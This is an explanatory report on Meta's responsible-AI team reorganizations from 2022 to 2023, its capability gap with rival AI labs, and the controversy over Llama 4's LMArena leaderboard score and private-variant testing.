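# Meta's responsible-AI reorganizations and its effort to catch up in AI, 2023–2025

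## What were Meta's responsible-AI teams, and what could explain their fate?

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and is one of the world's largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its AI systems rank the posts and choose the advertisements that more than three billion people see. Since February 2023 it has also released Llama, a family of language models, the technology behind chatbots. In November 2023 the company dispersed its Responsible AI (RAI) team, which had worked on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability across its AI systems. Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, and that summer Meta began spending billions of dollars on a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

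Meta was behind in the AI race and may have given up safety work to go faster. But it had already closed one responsibility team and moved the RAI team to an unlikely part of the company in 2022, months before ChatGPT started that race. Much of those teams' work also had little to do with the dangers people now mean by "AI safety".

### Responsible AI and catastrophic risk

Engineers train an AI model on data instead of programming its behaviour line by line, so it picks up whatever patterns the data hold. In the late 2010s, companies used the phrase "responsible AI" for work on the everyday harms that follow. A model may work worse for some groups of people than for others, expose private information, or make decisions that nobody can explain to the person affected. Facebook (2021), as Meta was then called, sorted its efforts into five "pillars": privacy and security, fairness and inclusion,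 robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance.

Catastrophic risk, a separate subject, means very large harm, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Meta did not publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them, until February 2025. Meta (2025) counted an outcome only if it met four conditions. Testers had to be able to simulate a plausible causal path to it. The harm had to be devastating and on a large scale. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. Its effects had to be immediate or beyond remedy. Discrimination in housing advertisements, a long-standing concern of Meta's fairness work, fails the "net new" condition because landlords already discriminated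 without AI. The second framework, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control to the list of catastrophic risks and left the broader set of harms to separate governance practices.

A company can therefore lose its fairness specialists and still test more thoroughly whether its models help with weapons, or the reverse. The two kinds of work share some methods. Facebook already had a red team in 2021, a group that tries to make systems misbehave to expose their weaknesses, but it targeted the filters that catch banned content. The closest the five pillars came to addressing loss of control was a sentence about letting people monitor AI systems and intervene where necessary. Judging by the company's public accounts, it had hardly any catastrophic-risk work in 2022 that a reorganization could have ended.

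### What the teams did

Meta's organized AI research dates from 2013. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, by the journalist Karen Hao (2021), describes how chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer set up two groups. FAIR did fundamental research, and they recruited Yann LeCun, one of the best-known scientists in the field, to lead it. Applied Machine Learning, which Joaquin Quiñonero Candela soon took over, put AI into products. His group's tools made building models so easy that by mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers were using them and had trained over a million models.

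The responsibility work grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Schroepfer then asked Quiñonero Candela to examine how the company's algorithms affected society, and the Society and AI Lab began that April with five people. Its members hoped it would become a hub with the power to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines, but former employees told Hao that work which did nothing for growth struggled to find money or support. In September 2018, when Republican politicians were accusing Facebook of suppressing conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela and made bias in AI his top priority. Money and staff followed. According to Hao, the lab merged with a data-privacy group in 2020 to form the Responsible AI team.

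The team's best-known product was Fairness Flow, a tool that compares how well a model performs for different groups of people. It can run the same comparison on the labels that human reviewers give to training data. These comparisons are useful because averages can hide failures. For example, a speech recognizer might get 96 percent of words right for nine-tenths of its users and 76 percent for the remaining tenth, who have a different accent. Its overall score would be 94 percent, which doesn't reveal the gap. An engineer who sees the gap can broaden the training data or try a simpler or more complex model. In *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, Kloumann and Tannen (2021), two Facebook managers, conceded that the tool could not analyze every type of model or settle questions of fairness on its own. Fairness Flow offered engineers four definitions of fairness, which can conflict.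 The speech recognizer would fail a rule requiring equal accuracy across groups but pass one requiring at least 75 percent accuracy for every group.

Besides the tool, Facebook described the team's fairness consultations for product teams, a framework for rating how mature a product's fairness work was, and "model cards", which are short, standard descriptions of what a model does. The team had also begun to develop an impact assessment for AI products.

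RAI lacked authority. Hao found that in early 2021 no team working directly on the news feed or advertising had to test its models for fairness, and that pay still depended on engagement and growth. (Three months later Facebook wrote that it aimed to eventually require fairness goals of all product teams.) RAI also had no mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation, which Hao thought was the more serious problem. Quiñonero Candela told her that this was other teams' job.

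Other departments could also act on their own idea of fairness. The team's guidance allowed a misinformation detector to flag more posts by conservatives if conservatives posted more misinformation. Members of the policy department under Joel Kaplan wanted detectors to affect conservatives no more than liberals, and a former researcher told Hao that they once blocked a medical misinformation detector for that reason. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such behaviour.

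A separate team, Responsible Innovation, advised on products earlier, while they were still being designed. In *Breadth & depth*, its founder, vice president Margaret Stewart (2021), compared the team to a general practitioner who looks at the whole patient and refers particular problems to specialists, including the people working on responsible AI. The team held office hours and "foresight workshops", where product teams could work through ten topics, such as autonomy, economic security and well-being, and ask who might misuse the product or be harmed by it. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies'* repeats an example from the Wall Street Journal, in which the team advised Facebook Dating not to include a filter by race.

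These teams were small for a company of Meta's size. Responsible Innovation had about two dozen people. The neighbouring civil rights team had nine in January 2022, according to Axios' *Meta's civil rights chief aims to "turn the knob" for good* (2022). Meta then employed nearly 70,000 people.

### The reorganizations of 2022

On June 2, 2022, Meta broke up the central division that had held its AI teams. Andrew Bosworth, Schroepfer's successor, wrote in the announcement that a central organization had made it hard to integrate AI deeply enough into products, so ownership would pass to the product groups (Meta, 2022). The teams behind recommendations and advertising went to product engineering. FAIR went to the research arm of Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets. The general idea was not unusual. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists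 similar moves at Microsoft and Google.

RAI joined a group called Social Impact, a move that the stated reason explains poorly. Judging by Meta's *Social impact* page, the group worked on fundraising tools and crisis response. The move took RAI away from the other AI teams without putting it beside the engineers who built feed ranking or advertising.

Responsible Innovation closed three months later. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that most members would get other roles but that Meta did not guarantee everyone a job. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals and, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its "Responsible Innovation Team"* (2022), argued that teams devoted to single issues would make better use of the resources. The argument has some merit, since in Stewart's comparison the specialists treat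 the patient. But without the general practitioner, nobody has the job of looking at a whole product early, before it is clear which specialist to call.

RAI itself continued. Its director co-signed a January 2023 update in which Meta (2023) described new datasets for measuring bias, "system cards" that explain how an AI system works, and a method for correcting who sees housing ads. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six weeks earlier, on November 30, 2022. Both reorganizations were already complete by then, so a rush to catch up with ChatGPT cannot have caused either of them.

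### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

Outsiders can judge a company's safety posture, meaning what it does about harm, by how many people work on safety, whom they report to and whether they can stop a launch. They can also look at the tests it runs before a release, its written rules, which models it releases and in what form, and how much it discloses. One form of disclosure is a preparedness report, which sets out a model's catastrophic-risk tests, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Staffing gets the most press attention but is probably the weakest sign on its own, because a team can disappear from the organization chart while its members continue the same work. CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* reports that Meta said this about its Responsible Innovation team.

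At least five things could explain these signs at Meta, and more than one may apply. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University told TechTarget that there could be several "nonexclusive reasons" for the 2023 dispersal.

Cost-cutting fits the events of 2022 best. That July, Meta reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and Zuckerberg told investors and staff to expect smaller teams. By September its shares had lost more than half their value since January, and companywide layoffs followed in November. Zvika Krieger, a former head of Responsible Innovation, said in *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker* (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022) that such teams face "a higher bar" once budgets tighten. If money was the main cause, safety cuts should coincide with general layoffs and stop when the company is spending freely. Microsoft laid off an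 ethics team as part of 10,000 job cuts while it was leading in AI products, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, so a company need not be behind in AI to make this kind of cut.

Law and public scrutiny do more to explain why the teams existed. Vanham and colleagues trace the industry's responsible-innovation teams to the Cambridge Analytica affair, for which the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion. Schroepfer also expected Congress to regulate algorithmic discrimination, though Facebook told Hao that this was not a motive and that it had built RAI "because it was the right thing to do."

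Meta's correction of how it delivers housing advertisements is harder to attribute to good intentions alone. Its system compares the people who see an advertisement with the audience the advertiser selected, by age, gender and estimated race, then adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. Meta designed the system as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice and had begun to roll it out by January 2023, four months after closing a team that no such settlement protected. If legal pressure determines which work survives, testing and disclosure should increase when rules become binding, and voluntary work should be cut first.

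The influence of leaders' views is harder to isolate, because Zuckerberg has run Meta throughout, though his 2018 meeting with Quiñonero Candela shows how much a single decision at the top could do for a team's budget. If leaders' views drive the safety posture, it should shift when the leaders change, but 2022 is not a clear case. Schroepfer had told Hao that a central team remains necessary even as product teams take on more of the work, and Meta dropped the central structure within months of Bosworth replacing him. Yet Bosworth credited the plan to Jerome Pesenti, who had run the AI division since 2018 and had served under both men. RAI had also lost its founder earlier. Quiñonero Candela held his post there only until September 2021, according to MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Perspectives*.

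Meta's release strategy could also have shaped its safety work. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service. Once weights are public, the developer cannot recall them or cut off an abuser, and misuse is harder to prevent and trace (IISD, *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*). One would therefore expect a company committed to open weights to put its effort into tools and advice for outside developers, such as the Responsible Use Guide that Meta's *Building generative AI responsibly* (2023) refers to, and to have few controls after release. One would also expect it to care most about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do, which is close to the "net new" condition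 in the 2025 framework. The release strategy cannot explain what happened to teams that worked on feeds and advertisements, but it might explain the safety work on Llama. A good test is what changes when Meta keeps a strong model closed.

The remaining possible explanation is the pressure to catch up. Making a system safe takes time or money, or reduces performance, which researchers call the alignment tax. A trailing developer, one whose best model is clearly weaker than the leaders', may decide that it cannot accept this tax, and formal models of racing describe the trade-off precisely. If this happened at Meta, cuts to responsible-AI teams should come when the gap widens, safety staff should move into product work, and the pressure should ease as the gap closes. The events of 2022 show that Meta could cut such teams without a race of this kind, but the race may still have had an effect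 afterwards.

The date of the RAI team's dispersal does not establish its cause either. Newsio's *Facebook parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) mentions both Meta's efforts to catch up in AI and the end of its "year of efficiency", Zuckerberg's term for a year of layoffs and merged teams. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (May 2026) still placed the company behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lag lasting years cannot by itself explain sudden changes in safety work unless the gap widened or narrowed around the time of those changes.

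## How far behind the leading AI developers was Meta?

Meta trailed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for most of the period from 2023 to 2025. It almost caught up in mid-2024 but was far behind again by the end of that year.

### The gap at each release

The research organization Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, differ by roughly eight points. The table compares each of Meta's main models with the best-scoring rival already out at the time. It uses the edition of the index that Edwards and Emberson (2026) published with *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

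| Meta's model | Release | Score | Best rival | Rival's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.1 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 126.0 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 122.7 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 127.6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 130.0 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 145.1 | 12 |

Each score has an error range several points wide. The ranges for Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely overlap, so for practical purposes Meta was level with the leaders in July 2024. The ranges for Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro do not overlap.

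Epoch AI's older edition of the index, from October 2025, also covers the first LLaMA, released in February 2023. The largest LLaMA scored 110.9, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than three weeks later, scored 125.6. The older edition puts Llama 2 nine points behind GPT-4 and the newer one puts it 13 behind, so differences of a few points mean little. Both editions show Meta well behind throughout 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls Llama 2 the first open model to approach the best models of the day, but that probably reflects how weak other open models were in 2023 more than how close Meta was to the leaders.

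Meta caught up in 2024 partly because the leaders had slowed down. TIME reported that year that Epoch AI estimated Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Yet it scored only one point below the best model available, because the top score had risen by four points in the meantime.

Then progress at the top sped up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. It scored 136.0, and the full o1 reached 142.8 in December. Meta's best model still stood at 129.1, so the gap was back to about 14 points nearly four months before Llama 4 came out. Llama 4 Maverick was not a reasoning model either, but it was less than five points behind GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest non-reasoning model. More than half of the gap in April 2025 therefore came from Meta's lack of a reasoning model.

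Meta's practice of releasing weights does not explain the lag. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and R1 came within three points of o1. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the distance between open and closed models was at its smallest around then. Meta was losing ground at the very time when open-weight models as a group came closest to the leaders. (The same analysis gives a reason to treat all these scores with some care. In 2026 open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private, so an index that draws on public tests may flatter them.)

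If the effort to catch up drove Meta's safety decisions, the pressure should have been strong throughout 2023, weak in mid-2024 and strong again from the last months of 2024. It should also have eased in 2026, when Muse Spark, a closed model, came within three points of the best model and, according to Fortune (2026), seemed to return Meta to the race. Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, when the gap was wide. But the gap had opened eight months earlier with GPT-4, and Llama 2 had if anything narrowed it since. The lag could still have contributed to that decision, but as a long-standing problem rather than a sudden loss of ground.

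The index is a later reconstruction, though. Executives at the time relied on leaderboards, their own tests and news about rivals, and they may have felt behind even when the scores now suggest they were not.

### DeepSeek and the release of Llama 4

Meta's models were at least among the best that anyone could download until DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. V3 scored four points above Llama 3.1 405B on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with less than a tenth of the computation Meta used for Llama. DeepSeek released R1 a few weeks later, and it scored almost seven points above V3.

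This was awkward for Meta, which was spending billions of dollars on the same kind of product. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers*, relayed a report by The Information that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, two teams studied how to copy DeepSeek's methods for training and running models cheaply, one looked into the data DeepSeek might have used, and one considered how to restructure Meta's own models. Executives reportedly worried that the next Llama would not match DeepSeek's models, but Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, played down these concerns.

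Meta had reportedly postponed Llama 4 several times because it fell short of the company's own benchmark targets, according to The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025). Meta released it on Saturday, April 5, 2025. The weekend release surprised people, and Zuckerberg said the models came out then because they were ready.

Meta released two "mixture of experts" models, Scout and Maverick, which use only part of their network for each piece of text and so cost less to run. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical summary, each uses 17 billion parameters at a time, out of 109 billion in Scout and 400 billion in Maverick. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model still in training. Lockwood gives its size as two trillion parameters in notes on the Llama 4 family. Meta used Behemoth as a "teacher" to help train the smaller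 models.

In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta called Scout the best model in its class and said it could run on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Meta also said Scout had a context window of 10 million tokens, meaning it could take in that many words or parts of words at once. The most eye-catching claim for Maverick was its score on a public leaderboard.

### The score of 1417

The leaderboard was LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that takes into account how strong each model's opponents were. The difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

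P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the votes. Maverick scored 1417, which put it in second place. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Testers soon noticed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta had entered a version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it described as "optimized for conversationality". As heise online pointed out, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not made clear that the result did not apply to the model people could download. Nathan Lambert, a former Meta researcher quoted by VentureBeat, called the move "sneaky" and the results "fake". He also thought the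 experimental version was harming the release, because its style was juvenile, while the released model was "quite smart".

LMArena rebuked Meta on April 8, writing that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version of Maverick was a customized model, tuned to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head comparisons, with the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. Maverick dropped from second place to fifth under an LMArena setting that tries to discount such features.

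The drop was much larger when LMArena tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on April 12. It placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The exact rank means less than it seems to, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder also noted some odd placings, such as older Qwen 2.5 models above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, the difference between second and 32nd place is large enough that Meta should not have presented one model's result as evidence about the other.

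A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one, tuned for chat, happened to do well on LMArena. Zuckerberg later acknowledged that Meta had submitted a version optimized for the leaderboard.

### Complaints about the released models

Maverick's results on other tests were mixed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, first gave it 49 points on its index, one fewer than GPT-4o and four fewer than the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3. Maverick's price was up to a tenth of GPT-4o's. These are respectable results for a model that uses only 17 billion parameters at a time.

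Meta's Maverick and Scout models performed poorly on long documents. Fiction.live tests whether models can follow a long story, for example by tracking which character knows what. With about 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1 percent and Scout 15.6 percent. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens. The AI author Andriy Burkov argued that this figure was "virtual", because Meta had not trained the model on anything longer than 256,000 tokens. His argument is a good reason to doubt the advertised maximum, but it cannot explain the low scores at 120,000 tokens, which is less than half the length used in training.

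A user reported that Maverick solved 16 percent of the 225 coding tasks in the aider polyglot test, far below DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. VentureBeat also repeated an unverified post by someone who claimed to work in Meta's Generative AI group, the product group behind Llama 4. This person alleged that leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data to make the results look presentable. A model trained this way can score well by reproducing memorized answers, so its score is a poor measure of its ability.

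Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the Generative AI group, denied this: "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality on bugs. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that the services offering them would need several days to get their setups right.

This defence has some merit. Early results for a new model often depend on how a service runs it or how a tester marks it. Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 by accepting answers in a different format, but Maverick gained only one point from the same change. Bugs also cannot explain why Meta used a different model for the leaderboard. Epoch AI's index still puts Maverick 12 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro a year later, when the services had had plenty of time to fix their setups. Nobody has produced public evidence that Meta trained on test questions.

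### How private testing inflates a score

At the end of April 2025 the dispute widened from one model to the leaderboard itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million LMArena votes and found that some developers had been testing many unreleased versions of their models on the site under false names, with no obligation to publish the scores. Meta tested the most, with 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had the next most, with ten on the main leaderboard between January and March.

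Testing many versions and publishing only the best result inflates the score even if no version is better than the others. Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so luck pushes some up and others down. By choosing the highest, a developer also chooses the luckiest. If b₁ to b_N are the measured scores of N equally good versions, then

E[max(b₁, …, b_N)] > E[b_k]

for any single version k, as long as there are at least two versions and luck plays some part. Suppose, for example, that luck typically moves a score by about 10 points. The best of 27 identical models will then come out about 20 points too high on average.

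Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good in their own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less convincing, because in one place the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

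Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena, now called Arena, had its reputation to protect. It replied that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores that the authors had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping error ranges, so their scores did not really differ, and that any developer could test as many versions as it liked under a policy that had been public since March 2024. Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, including image models.

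LMArena is right that inflation due to luck fades, because new votes on the winning version are not subject to the selection. An 11-point advantage also means winning fewer than 52 percent of votes against an otherwise equal opponent, although models' scores are so close that even this can move a model up several places.

But the versions a company tests are usually not identical. Some suit LMArena's voters better, and choosing one of those gives an advantage that does not fade with more votes. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That would be true if voters rewarded what other users need. Maverick shows how much these can differ, because its chattier version won votes without any sign of being better at long documents or code.

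Private testing also gives a developer more of visitors' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues found that adding LMArena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI system, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues did not show that Meta trained on such data.

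Willison, the blogger, was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address what he saw as the main problem, that companies could test dozens of versions and hide all but the best score. LMArena had said it published scores only for models that companies released, but the 1417 score was an obvious exception. LMArena later promised a rule that would have applied to Llama 4: if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release.

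Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's other versions, so this evidence doesn't show how much private testing added to Maverick's score. Tuning the model for chat probably mattered more than luck, given how differently the released version performed. The number of versions shows how much effort Meta put into this one ranking.

### Behemoth and the loss of confidence

Meta delayed Behemoth, the model that might have repaired the damage. In April, Meta had described it as "one of the smartest LLMs [large language models] in the world" and claimed that it already beat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on some tests, according to RTÉ's *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) reports that Meta first planned to release Behemoth at its developer conference in April, then moved the target to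 June, and by mid-May had put it off until the fall or later. Engineers were struggling to improve it. Some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to be worth releasing, and others feared that it would not live up to Meta's public claims.

Such delays were common at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was also late, and Anthropic had not released the Claude 3.5 Opus it had announced the year before. But both companies already had stronger models than Meta's on the market. Senior executives at Meta blamed the Llama 4 team and were considering significant management changes in the AI product group.

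Meta never released Behemoth. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. Analytics India Magazine's summary of that report adds that the teams stopped testing the model after Meta announced its new superintelligence lab in June. In a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, Meta said it had never released everything it developed.

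Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave the fullest account of the episode by a senior insider. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His account implies that Meta chose versions to suit other tests besides LMArena. It does not contradict Al-Dahle's earlier denial that Meta had trained on the test questions.

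LeCun also described the consequences. Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", he said, and sidelined the whole Generative AI organization. LeCun's view of why Meta had fallen behind was that its product teams passed over new ideas from the research side in favour of what was "essentially safe and proven", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. ("Safe" here means commercially unadventurous.)

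LeCun is not a neutral witness, because he considers language models a dead end and was leaving Meta to found a company based on a different approach. He said he had hardly been involved with Llama since the first version, so he may have known about the benchmarks only from colleagues. His remarks about Zuckerberg's reaction are easier to believe because they match what Dow Jones had reported eight months earlier about frustrated executives and plans for new management.

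By May 2025, Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 researchers named on the original LLaMA paper. FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, built the first LLaMA, and a different team built the later ones.

The damage to Meta's reputation lasted. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that researchers still liked the Llama 3 models but had largely abandoned Llama 4. Zuckerberg had planned up to $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it for AI, but by the summer he had no leading model and no team he trusted to build one.

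## What happened to the Responsible AI team in November 2023?

On Saturday, November 18, 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was breaking up the Responsible AI team. Most members went to the generative AI product group, which developed Meta's chatbots and the later Llama models, and some went to AI infrastructure. Meta confirmed the move the same day and said it wanted these people closer to its products. The team had already shrunk well below its peak size.

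### A new product group and a shrinking team

On February 27, 2023, three days after Meta released the first LLaMA, Zuckerberg announced the generative AI group to "turbocharge our work in this area". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had joined Meta in 2020 after 16 years at Apple, led the group and reported to chief product officer Chris Cox, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). Its job was to bring the models Meta's researchers were building to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp more quickly. South China Morning Post's *Meta to form AI product team to keep up with chatbot competition* reported that the group started with dozens of people from teams across the company.

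Until then Meta had been more cautious than Microsoft and Google about putting such models into products. *The Wall Street Journal* later asked more than a dozen current and former employees why Meta had no leading generative AI product, and caution was one of their answers, according to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, a summary of the investigation. Meta had withdrawn a language model called Galactica amid controversy over its false statements, and had faced years of outrage over the social effects of Facebook and Instagram. But the employees also blamed a shortage of chips, the departure of many language-model researchers and LeCun's lack of enthusiasm for the technology, so safety work was at most a small part of what had slowed Meta down.

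Meta had laid off 11,000 people a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, according to Fortune (2023), and its "year of efficiency" followed. In March 2023 the Financial Times named Meta among several companies that had reduced their responsible-AI teams. When Bove (2023) asked Meta about this for *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, Esteban Arcaute, the director of RAI, replied that responsible AI "continues to be a priority", and Meta said RAI staff now worked more closely with product design groups. The only specific cut at Meta that Bove mentions is the closure of the separate Responsible Innovation team in 2022.

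Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* summarizes a Business Insider report that RAI grew from 30 people in 2020 to nearly 40 at its peak, then shrank to about 25. Staff reductions had followed the team's move into the Social Impact group. These numbers are only a rough guide, since they are estimates and Benzinga produced its summary partly with AI tools. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* also reports that Meta had laid off some of the team's members earlier in 2023.

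By late 2023 RAI was a small team with a narrower job than its founders had hoped for. One insider said its new purpose was to make sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti, the former head of Meta's AI division, said this turn towards compliance began in 2022 under Arcaute's leadership. He found it "reasonable" but acknowledged that not everyone did. The team still published more than 20 system cards for Facebook's and Instagram's recommendation systems, though some insiders thought this had taken too long. It also struggled with "competing interests and competing for resources".

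### What Meta announced, and what it left out

The Information based its story on an internal post. Reuters, summarizing that story before Meta had replied, linked the move to the company's decision to put more resources into generative AI. According to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), Meta said in an emailed statement that it intended to bring the staff closer to developing core products and technologies. The statement did not give the shift in resources as a reason. Those joining the generative AI group would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". Others would join AI infrastructure, which works on the systems and tools Meta needs to develop and run AI products, according to Verdict.

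Meta presented the change as a transfer rather than layoffs. It did not say how many people were moving, how many would keep their old duties, whether anyone was leaving, or who would now be in charge of responsible AI across the company. If the estimate of 25 people was right, "most" of the team could mean as few as 13.

Meta (2022) had given much the same reason for the reorganization that sent RAI to Social Impact as it gave for the November 2023 move. In March 2023 it had told Fortune that RAI staff were now closer to product groups. If that was true, it is unclear why they had to move again eight months later for the same reason. Perhaps the 2022 move had not worked, or Meta's idea of its core products had changed.

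The staff's new assignments suggest that Meta's priorities had changed. Much of RAI's known work concerned the systems that rank posts and deliver advertisements, which the generative AI group did not build, so many of the people who joined that group probably had to work on a new subject. Those who went to AI infrastructure may have kept shared tools such as Fairness Flow running for all of Meta's models, but Meta did not say so.

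Only four weeks earlier, Meta (2023) had told the British government that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". The UK was about to host the first AI Safety Summit and had asked leading developers to describe their safety policies; Meta's submission was dated October 20. On November 14, four days before the news broke, Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president for policy, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that bias and fairness were "another big area of investment for us" (transcript of *Large language models*, 2023).

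Sherman's remark could remain true without a central team, because a company can pay for fairness work anywhere in its organization. The written submission is harder to defend, because the team had apparently already lost about a third of its members and would exist for less than another month. Whoever drafted it may not have known that Meta would break up the team, and Meta has not disclosed when it made that decision. Even so, the episode is a good reason to give little weight to a company's general assurances about staffing, particularly when nothing obliges the company to keep them.

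The same submission also hints at how central RAI was to the newest models. It credits FAIR with a decade of work on safer AI and says that employees, contract workers and outside vendors had red-teamed Llama 2. The passage on red teaming does not mention RAI. Members of the team may well have taken part, but Meta could evidently organize this testing without formally putting RAI in charge.

### Embedded specialists and independent teams

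Meta's stated approach has serious arguments in its favour. Many of the decisions that shape a model's behaviour come early, when engineers choose the training data and decide which requests the model should refuse. A specialist who works with those engineers can suggest changes while they are still easy to make, whereas a central reviewer who first sees a nearly finished product may be able to do little except delay it. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that there was "some logic" to moving ethics staff closer to engineers, because each side would better understand the other's goals, methods and constraints.

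Product teams also find it hard to apply general principles that come from a separate group. A former Microsoft employee told Platformer that people in product teams would look at the central office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." RAI had a similar problem. It could not force most product teams to use its tools, so it had to persuade them, which is easier for someone who already works with them.

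An embedded specialist works for the manager whose launch the specialist may want to delay. That manager sets priorities, usually has a large say in pay and promotion, and can move the specialist to more urgent product work. People outside the group may never notice the move. The head of a central team can take a disagreement to someone above the product manager. A central team can also apply one standard to every product and is more likely to see that two groups are making the same mistake.

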